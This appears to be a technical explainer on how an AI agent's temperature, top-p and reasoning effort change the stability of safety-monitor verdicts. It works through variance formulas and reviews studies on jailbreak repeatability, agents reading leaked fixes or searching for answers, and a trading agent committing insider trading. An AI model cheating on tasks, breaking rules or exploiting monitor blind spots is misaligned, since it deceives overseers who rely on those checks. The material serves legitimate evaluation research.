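# How an AI agent's temperature, top-p and reasoning effort affect the stability of monitor verdicts

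## The agent, the monitor and the settings that control sampling

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line. People who deploy agents want to know whether the agents cheat, leak data or sabotage the work, but an agent can produce more than people can read. They therefore usually use a monitor, an automated system that reads what the agent did and decides whether to flag it. The monitor is most often another language model, and many papers call it a judge.

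An agent's output is partly random because the software picks each piece of text by sampling from a list of probabilities. Two attempts at the same task can therefore differ, and the monitor may flag one and pass the other. Three of the agent's settings change how often that happens. Temperature and top-p change the probabilities, while reasoning effort changes how long the model reasons before it acts. Results under different combinations of these settings sometimes differ greatly. An auditor who tests an agent under one combination (the audit settings) to predict the result under another (the deployment settings) is assuming that the difference is small.

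### From task to verdict

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, defines a task as one test with defined inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at the task is a trial, or run, and the transcript is the complete record of that attempt, including reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results. The monitor reads some or all of the transcript and returns a verdict, either flagged or not flagged. When a task is repeated, the flag rate is the share of all runs that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly.

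One run is poor evidence about that rate. Anthropic notes that success rates vary by task, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, and that an agent which succeeds in 75% of runs will succeed in all three of three runs only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The same arithmetic applies to staying within the rules. If an agent does so in 75% of runs, an auditor will usually see no violation in a single run, but has about a 58% chance of seeing at least one across three runs.

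*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides notation for the chain from prompt to verdict. The paper is about jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to comply with a harmful request, but the notation also applies to agents. A model L turns a prompt P into a response R = L(P; φ), where φ is the configuration, including the system prompt, temperature and decoding scheme. A judge J then maps the response to 0 or 1. The paper omits φ when discussing a single configuration, which is a problem only if results from different configurations are compared.

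They also distinguish J from an "oracle" s, the correct answer to whether the response was undesirable. Experimenters generally can't observe s directly, and they publish a count of J. The gap between J and s can be wider for agents, because the correct answer may depend on facts outside the transcript. In Anthropic's example, an agent's last message says it has booked a flight, but whether it did depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

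### What the monitor reads

A monitor need not see the whole transcript. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, compared three views:

- Actions only: tool calls, the tools' responses and the final answer.
- Chain of thought only: the written reasoning that the model produces before or between its actions, without any of the above.
- Everything, which is the view that the researchers generally use in practice.

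In tests, monitors that saw only actions had middling results. Those that saw only the chain of thought did significantly better, and those that saw everything generally did best. All the monitors were OpenAI models, so the gaps may be larger or smaller with other models.

By monitorability, Guan and colleagues mean how well a monitor can tell whether an agent's behaviour has some particular property, such as cheating, and they stress that it depends on both the agent and the monitor. For example, an agent that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French. A published detection rate (the share of violating runs that the monitor flags) therefore depends on the agent, the monitor and the monitor's view of the run. It also depends on the agent's settings, because they help determine what text the agent produces.

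### Temperature and top-p

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token. The model then uses the text so far, including that token, to compute scores for the next position, so an early draw changes the probabilities of all later tokens. In an agent, an early draw can also change which file the agent opens, and therefore what the agent reads next.

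Temperature enters at the conversion. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the standard formula. For a token with logit uᵢ and a temperature T,

probability of token i = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities stand. A lower T exaggerates the differences between scores, so likely tokens become likelier; a higher T flattens them. The formula has no value at T = 0, where software conventionally takes the top-scoring token.

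Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, removes the least probable tokens outright. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. The size of the set changes from position to position. With GPT-2, the model in that study, it tended to range from one token to about a thousand. Top-k, an older method, always keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p was meant to improve the prose, since the tail contains tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together are drawn often enough to make a text incoherent. The tail also matters to auditors because rare misbehaviour may start there.

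A made-up case with only two options shows how strong these settings are. Suppose that at some point an agent can continue in a harmless way, with probability 95% at T = 1, or in a violating way, with probability 5%. The odds on the violation are 1 to 19. Dividing the logits by T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so:

- At T = 0.5 the odds become 1 to 361, and the probability of a violation falls to about 0.3%.
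- At T = 2 they become 1 to √19, or roughly 1 to 4.4, and the probability rises to about 19%.
- At T = 1 with a top-p of 0.9, the harmless option alone already reaches the threshold. The software discards the violating one, and its probability is zero.

In a thousand runs, the same model would produce about 3 violations, 187 or none under those three settings, compared with 50 at T = 1.

These differences grow in longer runs. If an agent meets the same fork twenty times in a run, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one violation is about 5% at T = 0.5, 64% at T = 1 and 98% at T = 2. Real forks are neither identical nor independent, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

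Lowering the temperature makes the model's most likely option even more likely, including when that option is a violation. If the two options are swapped so that the violation starts at 95%, T = 0.5 raises it to 99.7% and T = 2 lowers it to 81%. Top-p doesn't remove every rare behaviour either, because it applies to each token separately and not to the run as a whole. A violating sentence of ten tokens, each with probability 50% given the ones before, has a total probability of about 0.1%, yet a top-p of 0.9 keeps every one of those tokens. The order in which the software applies the two settings also matters. If the harmless option starts at 95% and the software applies T = 2 before a top-p of 0.9, the harmless option falls to 81%, which is below the threshold, so the violating option remains available.

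### Reasoning effort

Temperature and top-p act on scores that the model has already computed. Reasoning effort changes how much text the model writes before it reaches a decision, and that text affects the scores. Raising the effort may well change the probability of a violation, but no formula gives the new probability from the old one, as there is for temperature, so measuring the change requires running the agent repeatedly and counting violations.

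Developers build the reasoning-effort control in different ways, so "high" settings on different models are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models with three levels (low, medium and high), which the user selects with a keyword in the system prompt. OpenAI trained the models to produce a longer chain of thought, on average, at higher levels. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes other methods. Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. The developers of Kimi K3 penalised it in training for exceeding a token budget on each problem, and in agentic tasks that budget included the contents of tool calls. Inkling was trained with a continuous effort value and a penalty per token.

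The meaning of an effort level may not even carry over between versions of one model. According to *Effort*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 does a different amount of thinking from Claude Sonnet 5 at the same effort level. The page describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". It adds that effort affects every token the model produces, so lower effort also means fewer and terser tool calls. OpenAI likewise describes its setting as guidance on how much to think, and the supported values depend on the model.

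Reasoning effort can change what the agent does. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, 44 software repair tasks in an environment where the project's history sometimes exposed the official fix. The agent read the official fix on 7 tasks (15.9%) at low effort and 33 (75.0%) at xhigh, the provider's second-highest setting. When the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, the agent still tried to look the answer up online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh. The study had no monitor, but one that looked for this kind of shortcut would have had several times as much to flag at xhigh. The difference between 7 and 33 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, but each task ran only once per effort level, so the results cannot show how consistently the agent behaves on any one task.

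Reasoning effort also changes how much reasoning a monitor can read. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased answers, reports that gpt-oss-120b wrote a mean of 24 tokens of reasoning at low effort and 86 at medium. The median at low effort was zero, so for at least half of the responses, a monitor limited to the chain of thought would have had nothing to read. At medium effort the model gave fewer biased answers, and its reasoning acknowledged bias more often (7.1% against 1.5%). These figures come from answers to questions, not agent runs, and reasoning length depends heavily on the material. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI reports that the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 tokens. Tool-using agents can also leave gaps in the reasoning record. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns developers that one conversation can mix turns with and without thinking.

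### Violation, detection and stability

A flag rate mixes together three measures. The violation rate is how often the agent violates. The detection rate and the false positive rate (the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags) together measure how accurately the monitor tells violating runs from harmless ones. Verdict stability is how likely two runs of the same task, under the same settings, are to get the same verdict.

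The stability of a monitor's verdicts does not show whether they are accurate. If an agent commits a violation in every run, the verdicts are perfectly stable whether the monitor catches every violation or misses every one. If the agent commits a violation in half its runs and the monitor never errs, two runs will get the same verdict only half the time, and this instability accurately reflects the agent's behavior. The flag rate and stability are the same when the agent always commits a violation and the monitor catches half of the violations at random.

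With only one verdict per run, nobody can tell those last two cases apart without knowing which runs contained a violation. Guan and colleagues therefore built evaluations where they know whether a violation occurred, such as coding tasks that can't be solved honestly. If the unit tests pass on one of these tasks, the agent must have subverted them.

In the two-option example, the agent's settings alone change these numbers. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of violating runs and 1% of harmless ones, whatever the agent's settings, and that its verdicts on separate runs are independent. If the flag rate is f, the verdicts on two runs agree with probability f² + (1 − f)².

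| Agent's settings | Violation rate | Flag rate | Share of flags that are correct | Verdict stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 18% | 98% |
| T = 1 | 5% | 5% | 81% | 91% |
| T = 2 | 19% | 16% | 95% | 73% |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 98% |

The monitor is equally good in every row, but an auditor who judged it by the share of its flags that were correct would think it poor at T = 0.5 and excellent at T = 2. Guan and colleagues avoid F1, a common accuracy score, because it falls as violations become rarer, even when the monitor's error rates stay the same. Instead, they multiply the detection rate by the share of harmless runs that the monitor correctly passes, which here gives 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79, at all three temperatures.

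With top-p at 0.9, the detection rate is undefined because no run contains a violation. This problem arises in practice too. When a model showed too little of the relevant behaviour, Guan and colleagues dropped that test from the comparison for every model.

In the table, most or all of the flags are false at the settings with the steadiest verdicts. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a general distinction between reliability, which concerns sampling variation, and validity, which concerns systematic mismeasurement. More runs will estimate the flag rate at T = 0.5 more precisely, but that is still the wrong rate for an agent that its developer deploys at T = 1.

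An average flag rate over many tasks does not show how stable each task's verdict is. A rate of 50% may mean that the monitor flags half the tasks in every run and never flags the other half, so each task's verdict is stable. It may also mean that every task has a 50% chance of being flagged in any given run. An audit that runs each task once cannot distinguish these two cases.

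## How much verdict variation comes from the agent and how much from the monitor

When two runs of one task get different verdicts, the agent may have behaved differently, or the monitor may have judged similar behaviour differently. An auditor needs to know which, because a better monitor won't make an agent consistent if it breaks a rule in only some runs. The violation rate, detection rate and false positive rate are enough for a first estimate of how much the agent and the monitor each contribute.

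### From violation rate to flag rate

Take one task at one combination of agent settings. Write a for the violation rate, t for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. The monitor can flag a run in two ways. Either the agent violates and the monitor catches it, with probability a·t, or the agent behaves and the monitor flags the run anyway, with probability (1 − a)·f. The flag rate p, which has nothing to do with the p in top-p, is the sum:

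p = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Suppose the monitor flags 80% of runs with a violation (t = 0.8) and 2% of runs without one (f = 0.02). If the agent violates in 5% of runs, the flag rate is 5.9%, slightly above the true rate, because false alarms (1.9% of runs) outnumber misses (1%). If the agent violates in 53% of runs, the flag rate is 43.3%, well below the true rate, because misses (10.6%) outnumber false alarms (0.9%).

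*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for language-model judges and credits the correction that follows from it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Solving for the violation rate gives

a = (p − f) / (t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this corrected estimate, with t and f taken from a calibration set of outputs whose correct labels are known. When violations are rare, the estimate is sensitive to errors in f. With a flag rate of 5.9%, the correct value of f gives a violation rate of 5%, but wrongly setting f to 4% gives 2.5%. If t equals f, the formula is undefined, because the monitor flags violating and harmless runs equally often and the flag rate carries no information about the agent.

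### Splitting the disagreement

The chance that two runs get different verdicts is one minus the verdict stability, or 2p(1 − p). This is twice the variance of a single verdict, which is p(1 − p) if a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0. A factor that explains some share of the variance therefore explains the same share of the disagreement.

The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, divides that variance in two. Among violating runs, the monitor flags a share t, so the verdicts have variance t(1 − t). Among harmless runs the variance is f(1 − f). Weighting each by how common such runs are gives the monitor's share:

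a·t(1 − t) + (1 − a)·f(1 − f)

The rest arises because the agent sometimes violates and sometimes doesn't, and the monitor flags the two kinds of run at rates t − f apart. This is the agent's share:

a(1 − a)(t − f)²

The agent's share is zero if the agent always violates or never does. It is also zero if the monitor can't tell the difference. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.02, the numbers are:

| | Violation rate 5% | Violation rate 53% |
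|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 5.9% | 43.3% |
| Chance that two runs disagree | 11.1% | 49.1% |
| Variance of one verdict | 0.0555 | 0.2456 |
| Monitor's share | 0.0266 (48%) | 0.0940 (38%) |
| Agent's share | 0.0289 (52%) | 0.1516 (62%) |

A perfect monitor, with t = 1 and f = 0, would hardly reduce disagreement between runs. Two runs would still disagree 9.5% of the time at a violation rate of 5%. At 53% they would disagree 49.8% of the time, slightly more often than with the flawed monitor. Eliminating the monitor's errors removes its share of the variance, but it also widens the gap between t and f, so changes in the agent's behaviour affect the verdicts more.

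The monitor's share also depends on the agent, and is about 3.5 times as large in the right-hand column even though the monitor is the same. False alarms account for 70% of it when the violation rate is 5%, and missed violations account for 90% when the rate is 53%. An auditor who measures the monitor's noise at one agent temperature therefore can't subtract the same amount at another.

The "monitor's share" includes some variation that comes from the agent, because two violating runs rarely produce the same text. Suppose a monitor always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, flagging the 80% of violating transcripts that contain an obvious clue and missing the other 20%. Its detection rate is 0.8, and the formula attributes t(1 − t) to the monitor, even though the monitor has no randomness. The variation comes from differences in how the agent wrote or carried out the violation,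 combined with the monitor's failure to catch violations without an obvious clue.

Having the monitor read the same transcripts more than once separates its variation from the agent's. If the monitor flags a transcript with probability q, two readings of it disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of this value over many transcripts is the disagreement caused by the monitor's own sampling, and the rest of the total disagreement, 2p(1 − p), comes from differences between the runs. The 52% and 62% in the table are therefore minimum figures for the agent's contribution. If the monitor were deterministic, differences between runs would account for all of the disagreement.

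The formulas also apply to only one task at a time. Across a set of tasks, verdicts vary partly because the tasks differ, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the law of total variance to separate that variance from the variance due to the model's sampling. Without this separation, 2p(1 − p) can overstate how often runs of the same task disagree. For example, if the monitor flags the same half of the tasks in every run, the pooled flag rate is 50% and the formula gives 50% disagreement, although runs of the same task never disagree.

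### What happens when a monitor rereads the same output

Few studies measure q for agent transcripts, but several have asked a monitor to judge the same text more than once.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature of 1, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Some responses to the same request happened to be identical byte for byte, so any difference in their labels had to come from the monitor. The labels differed for 0.44% of these identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% from Qwen 2.5 7B. The monitor and its instructions were the same for both models, so the roughly eightfold difference in noise came from the responses being labelled.

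Larsen's figures also give a minimum for the monitor's contribution with Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0. The label changed across five attempts for 81 requests, and in at least 9 of those cases all five responses were identical, so only the monitor varied. For the other 72, the responses differed, and the data can't show whether the model or the monitor caused the label to change. Identical responses are probably not typical, since a short stock refusal is more likely to repeat exactly than a long borderline answer.

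Monitor verdicts vary much more when the choice is close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for that question, but the median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other. For each model, the rate exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions, so a minority of hard questions produced most of the noise. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, which makes this a stress test. The order of the two answers was also shuffled between trials, and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour the first, so some of the flips may be order effects rather than sampling noise.

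Other repeat tests also involve grading or comparing answers, so they don't measure how consistently a monitor decides whether an agent broke a rule. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the steadiest judge on a set of chat questions, but it gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. These results still suggest that the judge's own temperature matters a good deal where the evidence is ambiguous.

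A higher temperature can make a judge less consistent without making it stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay graders at temperatures 0 and 0.7 and found that temperature accounted for 38–100% of the variance between repeated gradings. The average grade moved by no more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale for any of 11 judges. If monitors behave the same way, their temperature will have little effect on the average flag rate but a large effect on whether a particular run gets flagged.

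The best evidence on monitor sampling for agents is reassuring. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran monitors three times at temperature 1 over fixed transcripts, and the standard error was small compared with the differences between monitors. That result is for accuracy over a whole dataset, where errors on individual transcripts can cancel out, and for monitors that gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10. Yes-or-no verdicts, which can't give a borderline transcript a middling score, did worse in a separate comparison by Storf and colleagues. On a measure that has a maximum of 1 and rewards catching scheming at low false positive rates, one monitor scored 0.269 with a single yes-or-no verdict, 0.495 with the average of five, and 0.905 with a single score from 1 to 10.

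*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured variation from the model's sampling and from the judges in one experiment. Five models answered 80 two-part chat questions ten times each, and the same five models graded every answer from 1 to 10. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance from resampling the answer was 0.266, and the residual variance, which includes the judges' noise, was 1.486. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated variance from resampling was zero to three decimal places, and the residuals were 0.661 and 0.830.

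Those figures come from chat answers, so their suggestion that the agent's sampling hardly matters may not carry over to agent runs. Two attempts at a chat question by a good model usually deserve similar grades, whereas a violating run and a harmless one should get opposite verdicts. The factor (t − f)² in the variance formula represents that difference. Besides noise, the residual in Zhu and colleagues includes effects such as one judge's preference for particular kinds of answer. Their largest finding is that some judges consistently grade higher than others. Such differences between monitor models would shift the flag rate if an auditor replaced the monitor, but they can't make one monitor give different verdicts on the same run.

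### Three ways to report K runs

An auditor who runs a task K times can report the results in at least three ways:

- The single-run rate, p, is the chance that the monitor flags any one run.
- The any-of-K rate, 1 − (1 − p)^K, is the chance that it flags at least one of K runs.
- The all-of-K rate, p^K, is the chance that it flags every one of them.

When the last two rates count successes instead of flags, benchmark papers call them pass@k and pass^k. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced the all-of-K rate for customer-service agents, on the grounds that a business needs an agent to succeed every time. The formulas require independent runs with the same p.

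With K = 10, the three rates can tell very different stories about the same agent and monitor:

| Case | Single-run | Any-of-10 | All-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate 5%, monitor as above | 5.9% | 46% | about 0% |
| Violation rate 53%, monitor as above | 43.3% | 99.7% | 0.02% |
| Every task has a flag rate of 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Half the tasks always flagged, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% |

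The last two rows have the same single-run rate, but verdicts are stable in one and unstable in the other. Instability raises the any-of-K rate and lowers the all-of-K rate, so the gap between them widens as verdicts become less stable. Neither rate shows whether the instability comes from the agent or the monitor. If the monitor's false positive rate is 2%, an agent that never violates will still be flagged at least once in ten runs 18% of the time. If the monitor's detection rate is 80%, an agent that violates in every run will be flagged in all ten only 11% of the time.

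Both figures are based on the assumption that the monitor's errors are independent from run to run. In practice, a monitor may misread the same feature of a task every time, and repetition will then change the result less.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that K-run rates have to be calculated for each task before they are averaged across tasks. In one of their examples, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for a mean of 35%. The correct any-of-5 rate (at least one success in five attempts) is 75%, but putting the mean into the formula gives 88%. The correct all-of-5 rate (five successes in five attempts) is 8%, but the same shortcut gives 0.5%. The shortcut treats every task as having the same success rate, so it exaggerates the instability within each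 one.

Estimating the all-of-K rate from a limited number of runs introduces an error in the other direction. If the monitor flags c of n runs, Milletarì and Kundu show that (c/n)^K overestimates the rate on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of groups of K runs, drawn from the n, that contain only flagged runs. With 10 flags in 20 runs and K = 5, (c/n)^K is 3.1% and the unbiased estimate is 1.6%.

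Current agents can succeed at a task once far more often than they succeed every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of tasks, but its estimated rate of succeeding in all 20 runs was 17.60%. The second figure comes from the obvious estimate, which tends to be too high, so the true gap is probably wider. The choice of rate also changes rankings. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on the single-run rate (58.31%) and second on the all-of-20 rate (46.89%). These rates measure task success, and agents may be more or less consistent in breaking rules.

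*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only the single-run rate, often from one run. Papers on jailbreaks mix the rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that one method's single-attempt rate and another's best-of-many rate measure different quantities. Any-of-K is the natural choice if the concern is a user who can keep trying until something works, and all-of-K if the question is whether a behaviour is dependable.

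### Repeated verdicts in The Great Pretender

K can count runs of the agent or the monitor's readings of a single output, and the two measure different things. The distinction is crucial to interpreting the most direct comparison of agent temperature with monitor temperature, which comes from *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), a Qualcomm study of how repeatable jailbreak results are. The study tested five open-weight target models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The monitors were two versions of Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels text as safe or harmful. The targets answered single prompts or took part in conversations and had no tools, so the study covers how sampled text affects verdicts but not how agents' actions do.

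The main measure is an all-of-K rate: the share of prompts for which the monitor returns "harmful" K times out of K. Moving from K = 1 to K = 10 lowered it by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of target, monitor and jailbreak method. The two temperatures then had very different effects:

- Changing the target's temperature from 0 to 1 shifted the rate by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction.
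- Changing the monitor's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the rate by 15 to 54 points. In the largest case, the rate at K = 10 fell from 86% to 32%.

The paper may not show that the monitor causes about three times as much variation as the target, because its descriptions of what changed between the ten verdicts don't quite agree. Most describe repeated monitor calls on one fixed response, but one passage refers to regenerating the response, which might then come out safer.

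The results suggest that the responses were fixed rather than regenerated for each monitor run. At monitor temperature 0, the rate at K = 10 equalled the rate at K = 1 in every combination. If the target had written ten new responses at a temperature above 0, some would very likely have been harmless, and even a perfectly consistent monitor would have passed them, lowering the all-of-10 rate. The appendix lists a target temperature of 0.5 for its comparisons of monitor temperature, so new responses could have differed. Monteuuis and colleagues attribute the decline in the rate as K increases entirely to the monitor.

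If that reading is right, the repeated verdicts measure only the monitor's own sampling. The target's temperature affects which response the monitor reads, but the target isn't rerun for each of the ten verdicts. The 18 points are a shift in an average rate and don't measure how often two runs at the same temperature would disagree, which could rise even if the average stayed the same. Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar in their jailbreak tests, where the average success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied.

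The all-of-10 rule also magnifies small amounts of noise. Suppose the monitor always flags 86% of prompts at temperature 0, and at temperature 1 flags each of those same prompts with probability 0.906. The chance of ten flags in a row is then 0.906¹⁰, or about 37%, which lowers the all-of-10 rate from 86% to 32%. The single-verdict rate would fall only to 78%. Real prompts won't all be equally borderline, and the average flag probability could be lower than 0.906 if a few were very uncertain, but the all-of-10 rate can fall 54 points without the monitor reversing half its verdicts.

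The paper reports its largest effect inconsistently. The introduction states that raising the monitor's temperature "inflates" the single-verdict rate by up to 54 points, but the results section states that it lowers the rate by up to that much, with the largest fall at K = 10. The abstract mentions only a drop of up to 30 points when a jailbreak must succeed more than once. The results section is more credible because it gives the two percentages and matches what an all-of-K rule does when verdicts become noisier.

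Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that papers need not report the target's temperature, because it didn't change how the jailbreak methods ranked. An auditor who wants the actual rate rather than a ranking could still be off by 18 points. That figure is also uncertain because the sample may be small. The results section refers to an evaluation set of 10 prompts, but the appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each. If there were 10 prompts and five seeds, an 18-point shift would be nine results out of 50, too few to rule out a consistent effect of the target's temperature.

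## How temperature and top-p change what the monitor flags

In *The Great Pretender*, changing the target model's temperature moved the flag rate by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. In other experiments too, a higher temperature made some models violate more often, some less often and some about as often as before. Even when the average rate stays the same, verdicts on individual tasks can become much less stable.

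### A flat average over changing prompts

Chouldechova and colleagues started from a reported result for Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak method that changes only the model's sampling settings. Its developers reported that it succeeded on 89% of prompts against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, a method that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. But they drew eight responses per prompt under each of 49 combinations of settings and submitted the most promising of the 392 to the judge, while GCG got only one response per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the 89% could reflect the number of attempts more than the settings.

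To separate the two, Chouldechova and colleagues reused the 100 harmful prompts and the 49 combinations of temperature, top-p and top-k, and drew 49 responses to each prompt under each combination. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2, which brought the total to about 250,000 responses per model. The judge was a small classifier that always gives the same label to the same text, so it added no sampling noise of its own.

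For Llama 2 13B Chat, the average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. Although the average changed little, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one.

A short formula shows why this matters for verdict stability. Suppose each task has its own flag rate, and these rates have mean m and variance V across tasks. The average chance that two runs of the same task get different verdicts is

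2m(1 − m) − 2V

With a mean flag rate of 20%, the first term is 32%. If the monitor always flags a fifth of the prompts and never flags the rest, V is 0.16, the second term is also 32%, and two runs never disagree. When the prompts' flag rates move away from 0% and 100%, V falls and disagreement rises, even if the mean stays at 20%. The flag rates then take many more values, but their variance is smaller because 0% and 100% are as far apart as two rates can be.

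Here is a made-up example with the same mean as the Llama 2 results:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rates of individual prompts | 20% of prompts at 100%, 80% at 0% | 10% of prompts at 90%, 40% at 20%, 50% at 6% |
| Average flag rate | 20% | 20% |
| Verdict stability | 100% | 80% |
| Prompts flagged at least once in 49 runs | 20% | 98% |

An auditor who runs 100 such prompts once each will get about 20 flags in either column. If the auditor repeats the test at low temperature, the monitor will flag the same prompts. At high temperature, it will flag only about 10 of them again.

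Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the settings themselves did little to help the attack, and that the gain came from combining very random sampling with many attempts. They also sent each of another 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2, without a jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

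The average did not stay flat for every model, since Llama 2 7B Chat's rose more clearly with temperature than the 13B model's did. Both models date from 2023, and neither was acting as an agent. The rates for individual prompts are also imprecise, since a prompt with a true success rate of 6% would show no success in 49 attempts about 5% of the time.

### A trading agent at eleven temperatures

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, come closer to an agent audit. They used a scenario from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024) in which a model acting as a trading agent can commit illegal insider trading. The history leading up to the decision is scripted, and the model writes only the next turn. Libert and colleagues tested seven models at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p fixed at 1 and 300 runs per model at each temperature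 (23,100 runs in total).

| Model | Violation rate at T = 0 | Violation rate at higher temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% | Peaks at 53.3% at T = 0.6, then declines |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% | About 30% from T = 0.7 upwards |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | High | 59–76% across the range, with a shallow decline |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | About 0% | About 0% |

The written results include no temperature figures for the seventh model, Llama 3.3 70B. In the paper's other scenarios, a text-matching rule identifies the agent's choice, so the rates from those scenarios are best treated as violation rates, not as a language-model monitor's flag rates.

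The choice of temperature could decide the outcome of an audit of DeepSeek. The imaginary monitor from the previous section, which catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, would flag about 6% of DeepSeek's runs at T = 0 and 44% at T = 0.6. Even with a perfect monitor, DeepSeek's verdict stability would fall from 90% to 50%, the lowest value possible for a yes-or-no verdict on one task. Mistral's verdict stability would stay between about 52% and 64%, because at every temperature Mistral violates often but not always.

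Small temperature differences matter too. More than half of Qwen's increase came between T = 0 and T = 0.3, a range that many people would call "low temperature". If a developer deploys an agent at 0.3 and an auditor tests it at 0 to get repeatable results, the auditor could miss most of the violations.

These curves describe one wording of one scenario. When Libert and colleagues held temperature at 0.7 and changed details such as the company's name, the tool names or the phrasing, DeepSeek's violation rate varied by 70.7 points, Mistral's by 71.3 and Qwen's by 48.7. Each model's rate varied more with these details than with temperature. A reworded scenario could start from a very different rate and respond to temperature differently.

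The three models near zero also produced no violations in 27,000 reworded runs. Libert and colleagues point out that the models may have a robust disposition, or may have learned in training to recognise a well-known published scenario. If they learned to recognise the scenario, the flat lines are weak evidence of how temperature would affect the same models on an unfamiliar task.

Averaging is also a problem in the paper's main experiments, which use three new scenarios at T = 0.7. Libert and colleagues score how "decisive" a model is by how far its rate of choosing an action is from 50%, but they first average that rate over five paraphrases. A low score therefore doesn't prove that repeated runs of one prompt disagree.

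### How much of the variation is sampling error

Libert and colleagues also repeated the insider-trading test at fixed temperatures. They report that the results varied by 3–10 percentage points across six batches of 300 runs, and that a lower temperature did not reduce this "noise floor". It would help to compare this range with the variation that chance alone would produce between batches of 300 independent runs.

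If the true violation rate is p, the standard error of the rate in one batch is √(p(1 − p)/300). The gap between the highest and lowest of six batches is usually about 2.5 standard errors, and it exceeds four about one time in 20. In percentage points, that gives:

| True violation rate | Standard error of one batch | Average gap across six batches | Gap exceeded one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
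| 50% | 2.9 | 7.3 | 11.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| 5.3% | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 1.7% | 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Libert and colleagues don't specify whether "3–10 points" is the gap between batches or a standard deviation. If it is the gap, sampling error is enough to explain it for models that violate in roughly 30–75% of runs. If it is a standard deviation, chance would produce about 3 points, but 10 points is more than three times that, so something else must have varied between batches.

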